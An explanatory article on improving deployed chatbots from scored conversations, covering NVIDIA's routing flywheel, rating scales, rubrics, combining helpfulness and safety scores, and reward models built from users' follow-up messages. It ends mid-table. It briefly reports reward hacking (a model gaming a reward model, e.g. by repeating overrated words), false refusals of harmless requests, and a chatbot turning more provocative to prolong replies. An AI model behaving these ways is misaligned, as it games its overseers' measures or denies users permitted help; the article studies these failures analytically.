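# How deployed chatbots are improved from scored conversations

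## What does it mean for a chatbot to improve from its own conversations?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language, for example to answer customers, help staff find documents or keep people company. Each exchange (one user message and the chatbot's response) leaves a record, which often contains some evidence of whether the response was good. The user may have pressed a thumbs-down button, asked the same thing again in other words, or left. Developers can score responses for helpfulness, meaning how far a response gives the user what the request needs, and for appropriateness, meaning whether it suits its context and follows the rules on safety, tone and policy. They can then use the scores to change the chatbot, test the new version and deploy it, where it produces more conversations. This cycle is the scoring loop, which engineers often call a data flywheel.

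A chatbot does not normally learn while it talks. Its model stays fixed between updates, so one user's correction does not help other users unless a person or program collects it and acts on it.

That model is a language model, a program that takes in text, computes how probable each possible next word is, and writes by choosing one word after another. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers first set by training the model to predict huge amounts of existing text. After this stage, the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. The raw version of a large Meta model, asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, named George W. Bush and then went on to state governors, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. A model with further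 training named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Much of that further training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples to shift its weights towards the behaviour those examples show.

### One question through the loop

NVIDIA runs an internal chatbot that serves more than 30,000 employees, about 800 of whom use it in a given week. One employee asked, "How many vacation days does NVIDIA Canada have?" The chatbot replied that it did not have enough information. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes what went wrong and what the company did about it.

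The system logged the question, the response, the time each step took and the question's route through the system. A language model routes each question to one of seven specialised components, which cover subjects such as cafeteria menus, public holidays and company policies. It had sent this question to the component for holiday calendars, but the answer was in the company policies.

*Score.* The employee clicked thumbs-down. Over three months, users gave 495 thumbs-down and 729 thumbs-up ratings, which is roughly one rating for every twenty queries at the chatbot's usual volume of about 2,000 queries a week.

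*Select.* A thumbs-down shows that something failed but not where. To find misrouted questions the team used an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess the work of another. It flagged 140 cases, of which 32 were real errors. (The paper credits the judge with detecting routing errors at a rate of 77%. On these counts, 77% is the share of its flags that were false alarms.)

The team added the 32 corrected cases to 729 existing ones and removed duplicates. To build the new router, they fine-tuned a much smaller model on 60% of the remaining cases.

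In testing on the other 40%, the new router chose the right component 96% of the time. It also sent the vacation question to the policies, and the chatbot answered from the Canadian vacation policy.

NVIDIA deployed the change gradually. Shukla and colleagues recommend starting with a small group of users and keeping a way to return to the old version.

The old router had also scored 96%, so the loop's gains, apart from fixes to particular questions, were speed and lower cost. The new model is about a tenth of the size and takes 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. Routing errors accounted for only about 5% of the thumbs-downs. More than 90% had causes that this round of work did not address, so a loop can work as designed and still leave most complaints unresolved.

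Developers run an A/B test to find out whether a new version leaves users better off, which held-out questions cannot show. The test assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares the results. If developers instead gave everyone the new version, they could mistake a quiet week or a change in what people were asking about for an improvement.

### What a loop can change

NVIDIA changed the router's weights, which is the option that takes the most work. Developers can also change the instructions, the text that goes into the model before the user's message. NVIDIA's own comparison suggests that changing the input alone can greatly improve accuracy. The small router chose correctly 14% of the time without adjustment, 86% with prompt-tuning, which adjusts the model's input but not its weights, and 96% with fine-tuning.

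Improving a chatbot can also mean adding to the documents it uses. Many chatbots search a collection of documents and write their response from what the search returns. If the right page does not exist, somebody has to write it, because training cannot replace it. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot at Airbnb that suggests replies to customer-support staff, who flag missing documents as they work. Airbnb also uses the same staff judgements to retrain the models that search for documents, rank them and write the reply.

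Routing can also improve without a new router model. *FlyRoute* (2026) describes a system that directs developers' support questions to specialised AI agents, using a store of example questions and a profile for each agent. As the system worked through 7,211 queries, it added examples and updated the profiles, and its accuracy on separate test questions rose from 78.0% to 89.8%. After the first 500 queries, overall accuracy was up six points, but accuracy on server-hardware questions had dropped from 69.0% to 64.6%, a decline that anyone checking only the average would have missed. Accuracy on those questions later rose to 81.3%.

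### How scores train a model

The simplest way to train on scores is to fine-tune the model on the examples that scored well, so that it imitates them. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own responses, each response receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward ones less likely.

This takes far more scores than people can supply by hand. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a second model that predicts how good people will judge a response to be. They usually train it on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same message and a label marking which is better. Lambert explains that this format is used because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The label is only relative, so both responses in a pair may be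 wrong.

It also matters which model wrote the responses people are judging. On-policy data are conversations produced by the version of the model being trained, though practitioners also use the term for closely related versions. Models differ in how they write and how they fail, so corrections to an older model may concern mistakes the current one no longer makes. A working loop helps because the current version produces new conversations every day.

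All of these scores are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the real goal. A thumbs-up stands in for a user who got proper help, and a reward model's number stands in for the thumbs-up. Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so far that it keeps rising while the real goal stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model earns higher scores on new examples too, but the score doesn't quite measure the real goal. The model typically produces long, confident answers that rate well without helping more. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for instance by repeating rare words that a reward model happens to overrate.

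### Who scores and who approves

In the most cautious arrangement, people score the responses and approve each change. NVIDIA's loop was close to this. Employees rated the responses, and staff reviewed the failures by hand with some help from the LLM judge. But reading 250 of the thumbs-down cases for a different kind of error took so long that the team called hand review unworkable at scale.

Developers can have an LLM judge or a reward model score far more conversations than any staff could read, then have a person review the results and approve the release. At Airbnb, support staff do the scoring instead, a language model discards doubtful labels (about a third of the examples meant for the model that writes replies), and an automated pipeline retrains and evaluates the models. An update that used to take three months now takes weeks.

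Machines can also do both jobs. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a partly automated loop, though for risk management in online retail rather than for a chatbot. The system tracks a seven-day average of a live quality measure and starts fine-tuning automatically when that average falls 5% below its level after the last update, but the fine-tuning uses annotations and corrections to the system's reasoning. Loops of various kinds now run in live products, and *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) documents 15 successive versions of one chatbot over about a year. The accuracy of the machine's scores matters more as people become less involved in a loop, because an error in the scores can pass into the next version without anyone checking it.

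### An early example: the self-feeding chatbot

The idea is older than the current generation of chatbots. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues at Stanford and Facebook built what they called a self-feeding chatbot, described in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019). The model was tiny by present standards, and it picked each reply from 127,712 human-written ones instead of writing its own. But it had nearly every part of a scoring loop, and the experiments isolated what each part contributed.

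At each point in a conversation, the chatbot used the most recent messages, called the context *x*, to compute its next reply and an estimate *ŝ*, between 0 and 1, of how satisfied the user was with the conversation. What happened next depended on whether *ŝ* was above a threshold *t*, which the researchers set at 0.5.

If *ŝ* was above *t*, the conversation continued, and the user's next message *y* became a training example of what a person said in context *x*. The chatbot thus learned to imitate its users. This makes much more sense in small talk, where both sides do the same job, than at a help desk, where one side asks and the other answers. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that these examples may be of no use at a help desk.

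If *ŝ* was below *t*, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said. In one logged conversation, a user asked the chatbot about the last mistake it made, and it answered that it had a toothpick business. The user objected and, when asked for a better reply, suggested that it could have "told me about a recent mistake". That answer, *f*, became a different kind of training example, in which the model had to predict the user's feedback from the context. Nobody cleaned or edited these answers. In a sample of 200, about half would have worked word for word as replies, and the rest were suggestions, instructions or lists of options.

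The satisfaction estimate came from a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, which the researchers had trained on 1,000 contexts that people had rated. It caught 84% of the moments when users were dissatisfied, and 84% of the moments it flagged were correct. The researchers also tested asking for feedback whenever the chatbot was unsure what to say next. This was less accurate because it is harder to predict a mistake than to recognise a complaint after one. At the method's best setting, only 39% of the moments it flagged were correct.

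For the main test, the researchers used PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between pairs of paid volunteers getting to know each other. The model had to pick the reply a person had really given out of 20 candidates, so guessing would score 5%. Trained on 20,000 PersonaChat examples, it scored 30.3%. Adding 60,000 imitation examples and 60,000 feedback examples from its own conversations raised this to 39.7%. Training on 60,000 PersonaChat examples instead gave 39.1%, so the 120,000 examples from the model's conversations helped about as much as 40,000 more from PersonaChat. When the model was trained on all 131,000 PersonaChat examples, adding those from its own conversations helped less, raising the score from 44.7% to 46.3%. Feedback examples were more useful than imitation examples, with 20,000 of them helping about as much as 60,000 imitation examples. Feedback was also slightly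 more useful when some of it was collected with an updated model. Retraining the chatbot halfway through collecting 40,000 feedback examples led to a final score of 37.1%, compared with 36.7% without the retraining.

These gains are real, but they were measured by whether the chatbot could pick a stranger's actual reply from a list, which is a narrow proxy for good conversation. The people who talked to the chatbot were paid crowdworkers.

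Hancock and colleagues also tried training the chatbot on its own replies, keeping only those with an estimated satisfaction above 0.5, but this made it less accurate. Accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7% with the small training set and from 44.7% to 40.4% with the large one. Filtering helped a little, since accuracy fell to 19.3% and 39.0% without it, but the scores were far from good enough to make the chatbot's own replies suitable for training. The researchers then tried to train a classifier to spot excellent replies. Even with over 34,000 examples, and even when it had to find only a tenth of the excellent replies, at least three in ten of its picks were wrong. They explain that bad replies provoke a few recognisable reactions, such as confusion or a request to explain, whereas after a good reply the conversation simply continues, so a classifier would need the same skill the chatbot lacked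 to recognise one.

Jason Weston, one of the four researchers behind the self-feeding chatbot, later studied the same question with a different team and larger models that could search the internet. In that study, *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022), the team trained one chatbot on its own replies that a reward model had ranked highest. The share of responses that users marked as good rose from 33.2% to 36.4%, but the average rating for whole conversations fell from 3.09 to 2.83 out of 5. Training on better replies written by users raised both measures, to 40.3% and 3.37. Researchers still disagree about whether models can usefully learn from their own scores, though today's models score replies far more accurately than a classifier from 2019.

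Learning from what users say next, the other half of the self-feeding chatbot, has become simpler. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses no reward model or preference labels. It shows the model the user's follow-up message, computes how the model would have responded had it known what that message reveals, and trains it towards that response. Models trained this way on logs of real conversations did better on standard tests of following instructions. Both this paper and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to real users' conversations, used fixed sets of conversations rather than continually updating a deployed model on its own. The 2025 paper predicts major gains from such continual updating but leaves that experiment for later.

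## How do people rate a response as helpful and appropriate?

A thumbs-down, like those NVIDIA collected, doesn't show whether the response was useless, rude or against company policy, so developers ask people to judge helpfulness and appropriateness separately. The raters may be crowdworkers, trained annotators or experts such as doctors, and they usually follow written instructions.

### What the two qualities cover

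A helpful response often has to address more than the literal request. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists five things a response should take into account: what the person is asking for, the goal behind the request, standards they haven't stated, their right to make their own decisions, and their long-term wellbeing. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. Someone who asks for a fix to one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so a helpful response also points out other bugs, and it keeps the program in the same language. A rater who sees only the message has to guess at most of these things.

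Appropriateness depends even more on the setting. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service chatbot should behave differently, and that violence which suits a fantasy game would be wrong in a kindergarten. They distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone, which people recognise but cannot state precisely. Rating instructions can list forbidden topics, but tone is harder to write down, so raters judge much of it by their own sense of what fits.

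*Appropriateness is all you need!* (2023) argues that a chatbot's purpose determines what counts as appropriate. A general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose, and fiction and teaching often call for language that would be out of place in an ordinary conversation. Applying one standard in every context could make such a chatbot useless.

### Where they conflict

A complete response can still break the rules. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a case in which a user asked for the electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge remotely. Either a fireworks technician or someone building a bomb might ask this. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full. When the researchers asked for the same information more bluntly, o3 refused in a single sentence, which would not have helped a real technician. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained differently,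 withheld the specifications but named the relevant fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

The opposite failure is a false refusal, in which the chatbot politely refuses a harmless request. Meta asks its annotators to look for false refusals in every round of rating for the chatbot described in *CharacterFlywheel*.

Refusals are harder to rate for appropriateness. One rater might give a refusal full marks because it breaks no rule, but under the guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a refusal scores 0 for harmlessness unless it also offers a useful next step or tries to reduce the harm. Anthropic similarly writes that unhelpfulness is never "trivially safe". Developers need to decide how refusals should be scored before rating starts, because otherwise raters will give the same refusal very different scores.

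### Scales from 1 to 5

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example of rating appropriateness on a scale. A Montreal team built the chatbot, MILABOT, to make small talk in an Amazon competition. Its 22 components could each propose a reply, and a scoring model usually chose among them. The team trained this model on ratings from crowdworkers, who read the last few messages of a real conversation and rated four candidate replies. A score of 1 meant that the reply was inappropriate or made no sense, 3 that it was acceptable but not interesting, and 5 that it was highly appropriate and interesting.

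The team collected 199,678 ratings, read them, and found that people often overrated generic replies. A reply like "OK, but can you elaborate a bit?" fits almost any conversation. It becomes tiresome when a chatbot keeps using it, but a rater who judges one reply at a time doesn't see the repetition.

The researchers corrected the labels by hand. For four components that produced mostly generic replies, they changed every 5 to a 4. They also took one point off any reply made up entirely of very common words. They capped scores at 2 for the component that answered questions about films, because it had a software bug while the ratings were being collected. The corrections for generic replies were blunt, since even an excellent reply from one of the four components lost a point. Meta now deals with generic replies during annotation, by asking annotators a separate question about whether a response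 is a recurring template.

After the scoring model was trained on the corrected labels, about 8% of the replies it chose were ones that raters had called excellent, more than twice the share for simpler selection methods. About 46% were still poor or very poor, partly because many of the candidate replies were bad. Serban and colleagues doubted whether ratings of single replies would match the scores that Amazon's users gave to whole conversations.

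People also use rating scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports a study of aesthetic judgements on a scale from 1 to 5, in which one rater's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. Some raters gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, while others did so up to 81% of the time. A 4 from a generous rater may therefore reflect a lower opinion than a 3 from a strict one.

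A wide rating scale doesn't guarantee finer judgements. In *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) used conversations that people had rated on ten qualities. Several qualities were rated from 0 to 100, yet most of those scores fell between 6 and 10, as if the raters were marking out of ten. The test data used a scale from 1 to 10 for the same qualities. The researchers suggest that such mismatches help explain why their scoring models did worse on the test data.

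### Choosing between two responses

Asking raters which of two responses is better avoids the problem that some raters score more strictly than others, because nobody has to decide what a 4 means. In the aesthetics study, individual raters' rankings correlated more strongly with the group's consensus when they compared pairs (0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave scores (0.71 to 0.87).

People often change their minds when they only slightly prefer one response to another. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about people, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response 68% of the time. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called a response "much better", compared with 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but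 the researchers considered slight preferences too unreliable for testing models and used only the strong ones.

Even qualified raters find it difficult to compare two good, complex responses. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that different people often disagreed when they judged the same pair in opposite orders. Some sets of choices also failed to form a ranking because raters preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A.

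A comparison can also reward style. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta filters its pairs by how much the responses differ in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to score longer or more decorated responses higher. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found a similar weakness in LLM judges, which assertive or wordy responses swayed more in comparisons than in absolute scoring. Comparisons are also less suitable for judging appropriateness than helpfulness, because when both responses break a rule, one of them still wins.

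### Rubrics of yes-or-no points

A rubric replaces the overall judgement with a list of specific points, each of which a response either meets or doesn't. Rubrics have become common in work from 2025 and 2026, especially for expert subjects. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) lists four requirements for a good criterion in medicine. The criterion should have a yes-or-no answer, measure only one thing, not overlap with other criteria, and fit the particular conversation. "Medically accurate" fails the last requirement because it could apply to any response.

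*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) has a rubric for each of 450 questions about digital privacy and security. Each criterion is worth 1, 2, 3 or 5 points. A response earns points for including desired content and leaving out undesired content, and its score is the share of available points it earns.

In a worked example, a user destroys sensitive files by moving them into an encrypted vault, deleting the password and then shredding the vault, and asks whether all of this is necessary. Moving a file into the vault can leave a recoverable copy outside it. The sample response didn't mention this flaw and called the method thorough. It scored 24 out of 43 points, or 56%.

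That total combines two very different results. The response earned 11 of 30 points on the eight criteria about facts, and all 13 points on the six about delivery, such as whether it is too long, too bossy or unprofessional. Three of those 13 points were for putting the most important information first, although the response had put its mistaken verdict first. The rules also give points for avoiding faults, so a one-line refusal would score 18 out of 43, or 42%.

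Unlike a single rating, a rubric shows where a response failed, but someone still has to decide how much each criterion is worth. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers finance and law, experts chose weights from −10 to 10. A second expert then checked each criterion, and the experts agreed that the criteria were valid 93.9% of the time. This figure measures agreement about what to look for, not about whether a given response meets a criterion.

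Breaking a judgement into parts seems to help people agree. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, reports that Mallinar and colleagues improved agreement between raters by splitting numerical scales into yes-or-no criteria. The benefit is probably larger for facts than for delivery. When Meiklejohn and colleagues had a language model apply their rubrics, its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on factual criteria and 0.78 on delivery. They attribute the gap to delivery being more subjective, and suspect that both the model and their own team applied the delivery criteria inconsistently.

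Expert rubrics also take a lot of work. Every *HelpBench* rubric needed one specialist to draft it and another to check it, which is practical for 450 questions but not for the daily traffic of a popular chatbot. Developers can have a language model write the criteria instead. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) does this from several points of view, including a subject expert's and a teacher's. Criteria written from the expert's point of view have a weight of 3 for a factual error and 1 for polish.

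### Combining two scores

When raters score helpfulness and appropriateness separately, developers need a rule for choosing between responses. Suppose raters have scored three responses to the same message from 1 to 5. Response A is complete but breaks a rule on tone or policy, so it scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for appropriateness. Response B scores 4 on both. Response C is a polite refusal that scores 1 for helpfulness and 5 for appropriateness.

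| Rule | A (5, 2) | B (4, 4) | C (1, 5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | B |
| Weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, 0.2 on appropriateness | 4.4 | 4.0 | 1.8 | A |
| Same weights, with a minimum appropriateness of 3 | excluded | 4.0 | 1.8 | B |
| Scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then multiplied | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0 | B |

Using a weighted average means assuming that enough helpfulness can make up for any breach of the rules, at a fixed rate. It also means treating the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which raters may not have intended. In this example, A scores highest whenever helpfulness has more than two-thirds of the weight, and the refusal scores highest when helpfulness has less than a quarter. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a weighted sum to train a model that handles images and text, with the most weight on safety and a separate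 penalty for refusing harmless requests. Without such a penalty, a heavy weight on safety can make refusal the easiest way to score well.

A minimum score is reasonable for breaches so serious that no amount of help can excuse them, such as a leaked password or dangerous instructions. It is less reasonable for a slightly brusque tone. A minimum also makes scores near the cutoff very important. If a rater who is unsure between 2 and 3 picks 2, the response is rejected, however useful it was. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses this kind of rule. An unsafe answer earns nothing, a safe one earns half a point, and a safe and useful one earns a full point. A refusal can also earn the full point if the request couldn't be met safely and the refusal explains why.

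Multiplying the scores treats both qualities as necessary, because a zero on either one makes the combined score zero. OpenAI used this rule in training GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues score safety and helpfulness from 0 to 1 and multiply them. They count good alternatives and a well-explained refusal as forms of help, so the combined score still rewards a model for offering what it can when it can't safely answer in full.

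The researchers tested the approach by training two otherwise similar models, one with the new method and one to refuse unsafe requests. Three to five reviewers then judged each pair of responses to 2,000 real prompts, usually knowing only the prompt and the two responses. They rated safety on a scale, because a response can be unsafe regardless of what it is compared with, and chose which response was more helpful. They judged 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the other model, and found the new model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the other's 30%. They also chose which response better balanced helpfulness and safety, deciding for themselves how to weigh the two, and tended to prefer the new model's. These differences can't all be attributed to multiplication, because the new method also changed the examples the model learned from before reinforcement learning.

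In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh safety, ethics and helpfulness together in an overall judgement, apart from a few absolute limits. Safety and ethics generally come before helpfulness when they conflict. This approach handles unusual cases better than a fixed threshold would, but it makes the result harder for outsiders to predict or check.

### When raters disagree

Another rater might have scored the same response differently, but all of these rules treat a score as a fact about the response. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines doctors' 60,896 yes-or-no judgements of a chatbot's medical responses. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases, even though they had specific criteria to follow.

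About 82% of the variation in doctors' judgements depended on the particular case or on chance. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and differences between individual doctors, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4%. Doctors mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed about borderline ones. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving raters more of the conversation may therefore help, but probably only a little, because missing context and ambiguous questions explained about 3% of the variation.

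Disagreement among annotators can also hide progress, as an experiment in *CharacterFlywheel* shows. Meta had three annotators choose the more engaging response in each of a set of pairs from real conversations. It then trained two types of reward model, one that scores each response separately and one that compares the two directly. It trained each type on three versions of the labels: only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, every label including the contradictory ones, and one random label per pair.

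The trained models barely improved on the untrained ones when tested against one randomly chosen label per pair, with changes from a loss of 0.1 percentage points to a gain of 2.4. They gained between 3.8 and 5.8 points when tested on pairs where all three annotators agreed. For example, the model that scored responses separately and learned only from unanimous pairs stayed at 59.0% on the single labels but rose from 66.8% to 70.9% on the unanimous pairs.

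Arithmetic explains part of the difference. Suppose two of three annotators prefer response A, and the model is scored against one of their labels, picked at random. That label will favour A only two times in three, so a model that correctly predicts the majority's choice will still be marked wrong a third of the time. If training leads the model to switch from the minority's choice to the majority's on six such pairs, its expected score on them rises from two to four, a gain of only two for six real improvements.

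The labels used for training mattered much less. Models trained on contradictory or randomly picked labels did almost as well on the unanimous test as models trained only on unanimous pairs, presumably because annotators' individual quirks cancel out over many examples. A team with a limited budget could therefore collect one label for each training pair and pay several people to label each test pair. However, Meta's annotators judged how engaging a response was, and the company warns that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement in training too. Unanimous pairs are also easier to judge, so a model that does well on them may still do poorly on the borderline responses that people disagree about most.

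## What can be learned from how users react?

Paid raters see only a small sample of conversations, and they often have to guess what the user wanted. Users know what they wanted, and developers can log their reactions at almost no cost. Users give explicit feedback on purpose, by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, ticking a reason or writing a comment. Developers infer implicit feedback from behaviour, such as rephrasing a request. Nearly all of these reactions have more than one possible cause.

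| Reaction | Usual interpretation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | The response was bad | The user dislikes the whole feature, or a proper refusal |
| Rephrasing the request | The chatbot misunderstood it | The user has changed their mind |
| Correcting the chatbot | The response contained an error | The user is mistaken |
| Thanks or praise | The response helped | The chatbot did something it should have refused to do |
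| Continuing to talk | The user is interested | The problem still isn't solved |
| Leaving | The user gave up | The user got what they came for |
| Copying the response | The response was useful | The user wants to show someone a mistake |

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe two difficulties with learning from clicks, copies and skips. First, someone who doesn't react to a response may still have found it useful. Second, some responses attract reactions more readily than others. If people copy code more often than advice, for example, a reward model that learns from raw counts could learn to score code higher. Wang and colleagues try to correct for both problems statistically.

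Users rarely give explicit feedback, so some researchers have tried tracking their mouse movements and gaze instead. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowdworkers and used their webcams to work out which part of a response they were looking at. Adding this data to a text-only reward model raised its accuracy from 55% to 64%. A website can easily collect mouse movements, but few people are likely to let a chatbot track their gaze through a webcam.

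### Replying and leaving

An older approach looks at whether users keep talking and ignores most of what they write. Pang, Roller and colleagues tried this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), with 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had released to the public for small talk. They used several rules to label each message good or bad based on what the user did next. One rule counted a message as good if the user replied at all. Another required a reply of at least 20 words, and a third required at least five words and a joyful tone.

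For each rule, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation so far. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate messages at each point, and the classifier picked the one with the best prediction. Crowdworkers compared the chosen messages with the ordinary chatbot's messages.

The 20-word rule did best. Crowdworkers preferred its messages in 43% of comparisons and the ordinary chatbot's in 31%. The joy rule also helped, by 9.5 percentage points, but the rule that counted any reply as a success made no real difference (32% against 33%).

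That last rule also made the chatbot more provocative. An LLM judge rated 24.5% of its messages controversial and 12.5% unfriendly, compared with 17% and 9% for the ordinary chatbot. Pang and colleagues suspect that such messages provoke people into answering once more. Under the joy rule, only 8.5% of messages were controversial. With 200 messages per version, the rise from 17% to 24.5% amounts to 15 messages, so its exact size is uncertain.

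The researchers also tried to predict how much longer a conversation would last. They gave up because the classifier was right less than 60% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. A user may stop talking because dinner is ready, which can't be predicted from the chatbot's last message.

### How a model reads the next message

The content of the user's next message is often a better clue to the quality of the chatbot's response than the message's length. To use it, developers give a language model the user's request, the chatbot's response, the user's next message and a list of categories. The model picks a category, which becomes a label for the earlier response. For instance, if the user writes "I asked for Python, not C++", the response that contained C++ gets a negative label.

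*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses categories of user feedback from earlier work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. Negative feedback includes rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out and explaining how to fix it, and asking for something the response left out. The remaining categories are praise and no feedback.

These distinctions are difficult for people as well as models. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations as positive, negative or neither, their agreement was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose the right label only 55% of the time when it had to label every message in a conversation. When it only had to detect whether a message contained feedback, it found 36% of the messages that did, so developers who rely on a model like this would miss most of the feedback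 in their logs.

### WildReward: a reward model built from follow-up messages

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a larger model for the labelling and built a reward model from the results. Their conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models by users who got free access in return for sharing their logs.

The researchers first had the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, sort 10,000 follow-up messages. It labeled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers checked 200 of the messages by hand and considered the positive and negative labels mostly correct. Of the neutral messages, 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous response.

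As with the self-feeding chatbot, most satisfied users seem to have continued without commenting, so messages alone can make a chatbot look worse than it is. NVIDIA's employees, who had rating buttons, gave more thumbs-up than thumbs-down ratings. The products and users were different, but pressing a button to show approval is much easier than typing a message.

For the full dataset, Peng and colleagues used five levels of satisfaction. They dropped the neutral level before training and numbered the other four.

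| Level | Example of a follow-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "You calculated the last step wrong." | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | "Okay, next question." | dropped |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

The researchers also relabelled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a positive message within two exchanges of it, assuming that the user had been content throughout. This added 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%. They checked the assumption on only 20 examples, and it held for 18. The final dataset contains about 186,000 examples.

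Some of WildReward's labels come from another model's judgement rather than from users. The labelling instructions require strong evidence of satisfaction, but when a user's message is unclear, they allow the labelling model to assess the response itself, marking a good one as positive engagement and a poor one as rejected. By the paper's figures, about 55,000 of the 186,000 examples, or three in ten, are positive, although the first survey found 17 negative messages for every positive one. Many of the positive labels therefore probably reflect the labelling model's opinion or a generous reading of what the user wrote.

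**The training objective.** The four levels have an order, but the steps between them need not be equal. Peng and colleagues therefore used ordinal regression, a method for predicting ordered categories. For a conversation and response *x* with the label *y*, the reward model estimates three probabilities: that *y* is greater than 1, greater than 2 and greater than 3. Training minimises the loss

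*L* = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + log *p*₃),

where *p*ₖ is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, yes or no, to the question "is *y* greater than *k*?" The final score is

*R*(*x*) = 1 + P(*y* > 1) + P(*y* > 2) + P(*y* > 3).

Suppose the model estimates these probabilities as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6, which lies between an error correction and positive engagement. If the label is 3, the correct answers are yes, yes and no, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, and the loss is 0.72. If the user rejected the response, all three correct answers are no, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The loss is then 3.32, and training would push the score down sharply.

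Scores on this scale are comparable across different questions, so a developer could set one threshold and review everything below it. Reward models that learn from preference pairs are less suited to this, because their labels are only relative. On 948 responses from WildChat, WildReward was better than the conventional reward models at distinguishing responses that users had accepted from those they had rejected. However, it had an advantage because the same labelling method produced both its training data and this test.

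Results on standard tests of reward models were mixed. The larger of two versions, with 8 billion weights, scored 69.7% on a set of comparisons in which the worse response has the more attractive style, while the best conventional model scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a widely used general test, it scored 86.0%, well below the 95.1% of a conventional model almost nine times its size. Both scores are good for a model whose developers collected no preference pairs.

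WildReward also compared training sets of equal size and found that the one with ten times as many users produced the better reward model. Logs from a chatbot with a few very talkative users may therefore be less useful than their volume suggests.

Finally, the researchers used WildReward to train a chatbot model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model's average score across six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when WildReward scored responses the model wrote during training. When WildReward scored only responses collected beforehand, the average rose only to 58.6.

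### How 572 complaints changed what the model learned about refusals

Some users complain when a chatbot properly refuses a dangerous request. If developers treat these complaints as evidence of a bad response, the reward model learns to give such refusals low scores.

Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for unjustified complaints among the responses with negative labels. It checked whether the chatbot had refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. Complaints about false refusals, where the request was harmless, still counted as valid. The check found about 572 unjustified complaints, roughly 0.3% of the dataset.

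To measure the effect of these corrections, the researchers trained the smaller version of WildReward without them and had it choose between pairs of responses. The right choice was the refusal if the request was harmful and the helpful answer if it was harmless.

| Training data | Harmful requests: chose the refusal | Harmless requests: chose the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 90.4% | 72.0% |
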